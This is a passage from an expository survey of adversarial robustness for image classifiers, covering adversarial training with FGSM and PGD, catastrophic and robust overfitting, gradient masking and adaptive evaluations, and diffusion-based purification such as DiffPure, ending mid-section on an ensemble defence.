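minimum over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker faces the maximization inside the brackets, and the designer faces the minimization outside them. Nobody can solve either exactly for a deep network, so training approximates both. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the usual procedure, which runs as follows for one batch of images.

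1. Run N steps of PGD against the current network to find a perturbation δ for each image.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the labels of the originals.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

Each batch needs a new attack because the previous update changed the weights. Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ also depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ truly maximizes it, because moving the weights against the gradient of the loss at δ then also lowers the maximum loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth and the attack only approximates the maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell consistently during training.

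### One-step attacks on MNIST

For logistic regression, the maximum has an exact formula. If g is the score in favour of the correct class, the worst perturbation lowers it by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the two losses are:

ordinary loss = ln(1 + exp(−g))

adversarial loss = ln(1 + exp(−g + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)))

In the earlier linear example with 3,072 values, the perturbation lowered the score by 0.96. An image with g = 2 then has an ordinary loss of 0.13 and an adversarial loss of 0.30, so training tends to shrink the weights or widen the gap. At g = 10, both losses are close to zero.

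An ordinary penalty on large weights does not shrink when the network classifies examples correctly by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found this penalty too strong for a maxout network on MNIST. With a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, the network's error rate on the training set stayed above 5%, whereas adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.25 worked well.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training deep networks with equal weight on the losses for the original image and its FGSM version. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a maxout network with 1,600 units per layer.

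A control experiment showed that the improvement came from the attack and not merely from the added variety. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same size. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise moved every pixel by the full budget, and 90.4% when the noise was uniform within the budget. Most random noise hardly changes the score, so the network rarely learns anything new from a noisy image.

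When the adversarially trained network was fooled, its average confidence was still high, at 81.4%. The experiment also tested the network with the same one-step attack used in training, which turned out to be a more important limitation.

### Training on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and trained only on altered images. For CIFAR-10, their training attack took seven steps of 2/255 and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 in total. They compared three training methods on a residual network and on a version with layers ten times as wide.

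| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. They classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, which should be impossible if FGSM were finding the worst point in the ball. Training on PGD examples gave substantial robustness to PGD but lowered the wide network's accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

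Width mainly improved clean accuracy in this comparison, but very small networks could not learn the task at all. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, the smallest with two convolutional filters in the first layer and four in the second. Ordinary training could make the small networks accurate, but PGD training made them predict the same class for every image. A network that cannot represent a robust boundary can lower its loss this way. If it gives all ten classes equal probability, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, for every allowed perturbation of every image, whereas confident mistakes under attack can produce a much higher loss.

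With enough capacity, the MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest of their attacks, at a budget of 0.3.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

If the loss were a concave function of the perturbation, with a single peak, gradient steps would reliably find the maximum. The nonlinear layers of a deep network give it many peaks. Whatever point the attack finds therefore provides only a lower bound:

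loss at the point found ≤ largest loss in the ball

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the examples the attack finds. It can do this by reducing the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, which makes the network more robust. But it can also change the shape of the loss so that the attack stops at a harmless point and misses perturbations that cause a higher loss. The training loss can be equally low in both cases.

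A one-step attack is the easiest to defeat in this way. FGSM computes one gradient, at the image, and jumps to a corner of the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that this corner is certain to have the highest loss in the cube if the loss is linear there, so that its gradient is constant. The corner still has the highest loss if the gradient varies but each of its components keeps its sign throughout the cube. If some components change sign on the way to the corner, the loss may peak earlier and then fall.

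Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the image, rises to 3 halfway to the corner, and drops to 0.1 at the corner. The network gives the correct label a probability of only 5% at the halfway point, but FGSM tests only the corner, where the loss is lower than at the original image, so training has almost nothing to correct. Lin calls such cases "abnormal adversarial examples" in his thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) and links them closely to the onset of the collapse described next.

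### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. Until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the loss that PGD found was never more than 1.05 times the loss that FGSM found, so one step was nearly as good as many. Then, within one epoch:

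| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. It equals 1 if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the ball and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost at right angles. The network had changed from nearly linear around each image to strongly nonlinear.

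Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the shape of the bend by moving images different distances along the FGSM direction. A collapsed network was very accurate at 6/255, close to the step size used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. The errors had moved to places that the training attack never tested, between the image and the corner. These places are the closest match in the evidence to the pockets proposed in the original nonlinear explanation, and training on a weak attack had created them.

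A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise. On an unaltered image, the inputs to its ReLUs were mostly just below zero, so the units were off. Small random noise pushed nearly half of these inputs above zero. This changed the gradient's direction, because a ReLU contributes to the gradient only when it is on. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The researchers could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

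The collapse in adversarial accuracy is hard to reverse because it barely changes the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed 44% to 46% accurate under the same attack throughout.

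Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. Gradient descent on this loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. A slightly stronger attack may not reveal the problem either. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, even though the ten-step attack was already defeating the network.

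### Keeping one-step training stable

Researchers keep trying to fix one-step training because it takes less computation than multi-step training. An attack with N steps needs N gradient computations, and updating the weights needs one more. Seven-step training needs about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, while FGSM training, which uses one step, needs about twice as many.

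Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from random noise during training could prevent the collapse in accuracy under PGD. Without the random start, their CIFAR-10 network had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. With a random start and a step of 10/255, it had 83.81% and 46.06%. When they increased the step to 16/255, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero again.

One suggested explanation for why the random start helps is that it makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on PGD examples that they had forced into the corners of the cube, where FGSM examples also lie. It was as robust as a network trained on ordinary PGD examples, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over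 a short distance. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 36.35% with a step of 8/255. Shortening the step to 7/255 raised this to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% it reached with a random start.

Shorter steps only postpone the problem. At a budget of 10/255, the random-start method again ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Longer training can also lead to this collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delays it from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

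Recent work has returned to the idea that variety matters. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the restricted set of directions that one-step attacks produce. Teymourian and colleagues attribute it to the fixed size and direction of the steps. Both explanations are compatible with the experiment with PGD examples in the corners, which showed that variety is unnecessary when the attack is strong. A weak attack may still need variety, because an attack that always tests the same distance can more easily miss a network's errors.

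SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step and adapts it to the curvature of the loss. It compares the slope along the attack direction at the end of the step with the slope at the start. Let v be a running average of this ratio and α₀ a base step size. The largest step for the next batch, up to a fixed maximum, is:

α₀ / (1 − v)

If the slope falls at a constant rate from its starting value to v times that value over a distance α₀, it reaches zero at a distance of α₀/(1 − v), where the loss peaks. The peak is five base steps away when v = 0.8 but only two away when v = 0.5, and a longer step would overshoot it. SORA draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and the distance to the peak. Training already computes both gradients, so the method adds almost no computation. In one of the SORA paper's FGSM runs, a related measure of the angle between the two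 gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

Pan's remedy measures robustness on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped too far. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs without this reset collapsed. None of the four runs with it did, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the reset works only with an additional loss term that keeps the network's outputs on clean and altered images similar, because with plain FGSM training the running average eventually drifts too.

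### Penalising the bend directly

If bending lets errors escape the attack, a designer can add a penalty for bending to the training loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues did this in 2019 by penalising curvature. Curvature along a direction z is the rate at which the gradient changes when the image moves that way, so a small step of length h is enough to estimate it:

curvature penalty = ‖∇ₓL(θ, x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖²

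They used the FGSM direction for z. If the loss is linear, both gradients are the same and the penalty is zero.

Qin, Martens and colleagues, also in 2019, penalised the largest error of the straight-line approximation anywhere in the ball:

linearity error = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)|

Finding this maximum takes an iterative search, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the cost of the method close to that of PGD training. The formula also shows how much linearity can achieve. For an l-infinity budget, it implies:

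largest loss in the ball ≤ loss at the image + ε × (sum of the sizes of the gradient's components) + linearity error

The middle term can be large even when the linearity error is zero, as in the example of the steep but straight score. Training therefore has to keep the gradient small as well as penalize bending.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, trains on FGSM examples, which penalises steep slopes. It also adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment, which depends on changes in the slope's direction but not on its steepness. Training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, and in another test it remained stable for 200 epochs. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

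These results are better evidence of causation than the counts of linear regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could only correlate with robustness. GradAlign deliberately changes local linearity while keeping the attack the same, and the collapse disappears. Sudden local nonlinearity is therefore very probably why one-step training fails. It is less clear that local nonlinearity is the main reason ordinary networks are fragile. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that replacing adversarial training with penalties on curvature, linearity error or gradient size has not produced more robust networks than standard adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues also measured that training on strong attacks flattens the boundary without any explicit penalty, so local linearity and adversarial training affect each other.

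### Choosing between accuracy and stability

Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues used gives the designer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds such a control. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and, as Teymourian and colleagues describe, adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images:

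TRADES loss = L(θ, x, y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for the input x. The KL divergence is the sum over the classes of p(x) ln( p(x) / p(x + δ) ), which is zero when p(x) and p(x + δ) are the same.

The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes a network for changing its prediction when an image is perturbed. In a made-up example, two networks classify an image with two possible classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 at the worst perturbation, while Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

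| | Ordinary loss | KL divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Network B | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

When β = 1, the total loss is lower for network A, which is more confident on the clean image, but when β = 6 it is lower for the steadier network B. At β = 0 the total loss is just the ordinary loss, and as β grows without limit, the best solution approaches a network that gives the same answer for every input.

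The KL term penalises a change in the network's output between the clean and altered images, even if the network misclassifies the clean one. The term doesn't include the true label, so only the ordinary loss teaches the network which answer is correct. PGD training instead compares the network's output for every altered image with the true label.

The trade-off that β controls between clean and robust accuracy is specific to the TRADES loss. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports a family of smooth adversarial losses that gave higher accuracy than TRADES on both measures in every setting tested.

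### Robust overfitting

Networks trained on strong attacks can also overfit, but more slowly. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while it continues to rise on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020.

The results of Mądry and colleagues already contained a large gap in accuracy between adversarial examples made from training images and those made from test images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network ended with an average loss of 0.0218 on the adversarial examples it trained on, which were made with a seven-step attack. When a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore mislabeled at most 0.0218 / 0.69, or about 3%, of those examples. The same attack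 reduced its accuracy on test images to 50.0%.

The narrower network had a training loss of 1.11, about 50 times the wide network's, yet its test accuracy under PGD was only about two percentage points lower. The wide network's extra capacity let it fit nearly all the attacked training images, but most of that improvement did not carry over to new images. This result is expected if robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for their artificial problem. Later work therefore adds large amounts of synthetic data.

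The usual remedy is to stop training early. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014. The error on adversarial validation images was still changing after the ordinary validation error had levelled off, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop.

Robust and catastrophic overfitting seem to have different immediate causes. The training attack stops working in catastrophic overfitting but still works on the training images in robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on test images. Others look for a shared cause. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns too strongly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that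 networks lose features shared by several classes in both robust and catastrophic overfitting, with a very abrupt loss in the catastrophic case. Under either account, the two could still have different immediate causes.

### Why the method has lasted

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes PGD training as the de facto standard for adversarial training. Its advantage over many other defences is that when the attack finds a point in the ball that the network mislabels, the network trains on that point with the right label. The network can weaken the attack only by changing its shape to defeat many small steps from random starting points, which is much harder than defeating one large step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention two further reasons for confidence: formal methods have verified the robustness of small adversarially trained networks, and attackers failed to break larger ones in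 public challenges.

Adversarial training requires running an attack for every batch, needs more data, and lowers accuracy on clean examples. The resulting robustness is reliable only under the threat model used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it just beyond that budget.

They also tested the same network in the l2 norm. PGD found hardly any errors, even with perturbations of length 4.5. Such robustness would be remarkable, because perturbations of that size can change what a person sees. In a later version of the paper, they tried an attack that uses only the predicted labels and no gradients, and found that the network was far more fragile in the l2 norm than the PGD results had suggested, although it was still more robust than an ordinarily trained one.

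The likely explanation is the network's first layer, which had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels. A unit such as ReLU(x − 0.3) outputs zero for a black pixel, even if an attacker raises the pixel from 0 to 0.3. This removes the perturbations used in training almost perfectly. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 4.5 can turn 20 black pixels completely white, since √20 is about 4.47, and all of these changes pass the threshold.

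Attacks do not always need to concentrate their changes in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks limited by the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Against ordinary networks, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success when no single value could change by more than 32/255. The effect of this cap varied more among adversarially trained networks, so results for one kind of perturbation are a poor guide to another.

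The thresholds on MNIST also affected the test. Below the threshold, the unit's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate to PGD that a larger change to the pixel would affect the output. Mądry and colleagues suspect this is why PGD overestimated the network's robustness in the l2 norm.

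## Defences that hide errors instead of correcting them

The thresholds in that MNIST network corrected real errors under the l-infinity budget, but they also kept PGD from finding errors in the l2 norm. Many defences flatten or scramble the gradient and correct almost nothing. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the gradient becomes useless to an attacker although misclassified inputs remain nearby. Measured robust accuracy rises because the attack fails to find those inputs, even though true robust accuracy barely changes.

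### A staircase in front of the boundary

Take a made-up classifier that looks at a single pixel value x on the 0 to 255 scale. The image has x = 100 and the budget is 8. The gap between the score of the correct class and the score of its rival is:

original gap = (105 − x) / 10

The gap is 0.5 at the image and falls to zero at x = 105, so every higher value of x gets a wrong label. An attacker can see from the slope of −0.1 that raising x narrows the gap, and can reach an error in a few steps.

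One designer rounds the gap to the nearest of the values ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and so on, which turns the straight line into a staircase. Another designer replaces it with a function that stays level near the image:

levelled gap = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 110) / 10

| | Original | Staircase | Levelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at x = 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap at x = 104 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gap at x = 106 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
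| Gap at x = 108 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slope at x = 100 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label changes at | 105 | 105 | 115 |

The staircase corrects nothing, because its boundary is in the same place as the original's. But its slope is zero on every step, so a search that follows the gradient never leaves 100. The levelled function also has zero slope at the image, though its boundary does lie outside the budget. We therefore can't use the gradient at the image to tell the two functions apart.

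Both designers added a nonlinearity. The levelled function moves the boundary away from the image, while the staircase only hides the direction to the boundary. It hides it poorly, because the slope reappears at a larger scale. Between 100 and 106 the gap falls by 0.6, or 0.1 per unit, the same as in the original.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined how common gradient masking was among nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and the other partly, under the threat models used in the original papers.

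Three of the seven defences had a step with no useful derivative, or gradients that pointed the search for adversarial examples in the wrong direction. Two changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Two passed the image through a long chain of network evaluations, where gradients tend to shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The design of all seven causes the gradient masking, whereas in catastrophic overfitting a network learns it during training.

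When computing the gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced steps that had no usable gradient with similar smooth functions. If a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs. The table compares some of their results with those reported by the defences' designers.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
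| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding was designed to break the near-linear behaviour that, in Goodfellow and colleagues' disputed account, causes adversarial examples. It turns each pixel value into a row of binary digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds six of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged. But more than half of the range from 0 to 1 lies within 0.031 of a threshold, so an attacker can still flip digits for many pixels. Although the encoding made the function less linear, attackers could still reach the errors. Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over an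 ordinary network.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the original claims for both held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' method and could not refute its claims. The other method reached 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, close to the 16% its designers had reported.

### Signs that a search has stalled

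Since the gradient at one image can't expose masking, evaluators look for results that would make no sense if the attack were working. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks find more errors than multi-step attacks. The longer search has probably become stuck.
- Attacks that never use the network's gradients find more errors than attacks that do, although the second kind of attacker has strictly more information.
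- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds errors where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't produce many more errors.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. With adversarial training, it was 80% accurate under their white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different network.

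*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines an ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes. The ensemble's designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image grey, so true robust accuracy on the dataset's ten equally sized classes cannot exceed 10%. The reported accuracy fell as the budget grew, and the designers had cited that decline as evidence against gradient masking.

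These signs help catch a bad test, but a defence can show none of the five and still have hidden errors. Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case.

### Adaptive tests that still missed the errors

The usual advice after 2018 was to run an adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence against an attack designed for it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

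Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and defeated all of them. The thirteen included a method for speech recognition and several detectors. The table shows five of the image classifiers, all tested on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity budget was about 8/255 except for the diversity-trained ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured |
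|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class, used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All is a deliberate staircase. It replaces ReLU with a unit that keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units at once. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the score gap along a random direction and saw plateaus separated by jumps, although the largest perturbation in the plot changed the input by only 0.1%. When they averaged over thousands of slightly altered copies of each image, the slope reappeared and accuracy dropped almost to zero.

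That network kept practically none of the robustness that adversarial training should have given it. If a masking step defeats the attack used in training, the network trains on harmless examples and doesn't learn to correct its errors. Thermometer encoding also weakened adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 30% with the two combined, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues report the same problem with ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image.

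Some of the failures involved no masking. In the original tests of the diversity-trained ensemble, three of the main attacks stopped after ten small steps. A longer search with larger steps cut its accuracy from 48% to 10%. Mixup inference, which averages predictions over random blends of the input with other images, ended at 43.9% accuracy. Its adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the blending had added little.

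Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques, and they call the problem "methodological rather than technical". They also argue that no automatic tool can replace a hand-designed test, because for any fixed attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. They compare their attacks with AutoAttack on four of the same defences, and AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely.

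### Returning an image to the natural images

Purification tries to remove a perturbation from an input before an ordinary classifier labels it. If adversarial examples are improbable as photographs, a model of natural images could move each one to a probable image nearby. Purification doesn't require retraining the classifier and, unlike adversarial training, isn't specific to one kind of perturbation.

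PixelDefend worked this way, as did Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar output of a generative network. Purification can correct errors on images unlike those the generative model produces. But if the model can produce an adversarial example, a perfect purifier would return it unchanged, and the classifier would still mislabel it. Athalye and colleagues constructed such examples from the outputs of Defense-GAN's generator on MNIST. In practice, Defense-GAN's imperfect search often returned a different image, and their attack on the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time.

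Better image models revived the approach. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the input, then has the diffusion model remove it:

noisy image = √α × input + √(1 − α) × random noise

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. The designer has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. *ADBM* (2024), a later paper on purification, confirmed this trade-off, reporting that more noise steadily raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy.

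Along its own direction, an adversarial perturbation can be larger than the added noise, even when the noise changes each pixel value far more. Suppose α = 0.9 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise then changes each value by about 0.32, ten times the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. But a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, or 1.65 after scaling by √α. The noise is spread across all directions, so its component along the perturbation is typically only 0.32, about a fifth of the perturbation's length. The denoiser therefore has to remove much of the perturbation. It is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for perturbations that it fails to remove.

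Nie and colleagues prove two results in support of the method. Adding noise makes the distribution of altered images more similar to the distribution of clean ones, though the theorem does not say how similar they are at a useful noise level. The other result limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original. If δ is the perturbation, then with high probability:

distance to the clean image ≤ ‖δ‖ + two terms that grow with the amount of noise

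This limit is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the distance before purification. It therefore shows that purification does limited harm to the image, but not whether purification brings the image closer to the original.

The evidence for the claim was experimental, and it looked strong. DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported improvements over adversarial training of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and up to 36 points against kinds of perturbation not used in the adversarial training.

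### Why a diffusion purifier is hard to test

To compute the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to work backwards through every denoising step. The standard algorithm stores all the intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing those results. But the solver makes small numerical errors, so the gradient is only approximate.

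An attacker can ignore a purifier that blurs or compresses an image when computing the gradient, because the purifier's output is close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this shortcut works badly for diffusion models because they make substantial, structured changes even to clean images.

The other difficulty is that DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this randomness as a reason to suspect gradient masking. The randomness also makes "robust accuracy" ambiguous. Suppose a single run labels an altered image correctly with probability 0.6. A majority vote over many runs will almost always label it correctly, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one wrong label will fail with probability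 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme case, a randomised classifier that mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given run. An attacker could fool it just by resubmitting the same image until it was mislabelled.

### What remains of DiffPure's robustness

Within a year of the original tests, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how researchers were testing diffusion purifiers and recommended a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (2023) then reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 instead of 70.64%. The next year, *ADBM* put the figure at 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) measured 55.96% with exact gradients, and found that GDMP, another diffusion purifier, reached 40.97% instead of the claimed 90.10%.

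In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried to remove both difficulties. They computed exact gradients by saving the image after each denoising step and redoing the calculation for one step at a time, which takes more computation but much less memory. To control the randomness, they purified each image 50 times and classified it by the average result. The table shows their figures for three purifiers on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. One of the purifiers uses an energy-based model, which assigns low "energy" to realistic images and purifies an input by moving it toward lower energy with some added noise.

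| Purifier | Clean, one run | Clean, 50 runs | Robust, one run | Robust, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's continuous diffusion model | 89.00% | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 85.69% | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based model | 72.16% | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

Averaging over runs raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. A plausible reason is that averaging tends to give each image the label it gets on most runs, which is usually right for clean images and wrong for successfully altered ones.

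Randomness can also mislead attackers about how strong their attacks are. When Du and colleagues retested DiffAttack's approach over 50 runs, DiffPure kept 61.57% accuracy, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. They warn that counting a success as soon as one random run gives a wrong answer can exaggerate an attack's strength. The lower figure from 2023 was close to their own, but that agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

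The lowest published accuracy needs the same caution. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 rounds of PGD, from a small sample of 64 correctly classified images. The paper also notes that a diffusion purifier sometimes causes a wrong prediction on an image that the system otherwise classifies correctly. If that happened on 1% of independent runs, 100 runs would produce at least one such mistake for 63% of images. Even this limited test took two data-centre GPUs two days, which helps to explain why thorough evaluations are rare.

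The best current estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy is about 43% when it combines the results of many runs. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy at this perturbation budget, so DiffPure does correct many errors. Its robust accuracy is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their wide adversarially trained network, although the comparison is rough because the attacks were different. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 93% compared with 87%. DiffPure no longer has the large advantage over adversarial training that made it attractive.

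It is less clear how the purifier corrects those errors. It seldom restores the original image and, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, more often weakens the perturbation or redirects it into a smooth, consistent change. New purifiers keep appearing, and evaluation practice has improved. For example, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses a version with full gradients. Researchers also combine denoisers with random noise to prove robustness without relying on the strength of test attacks.

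### An ensemble with convincing gradients

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) repeated the pattern, though with better supporting evidence than most defences. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added. They attached classifiers to several of the network's layers and combined their scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each class across the layers, and then takes the third-highest result for each class. This keeps one very confident layer from determining the label alone.

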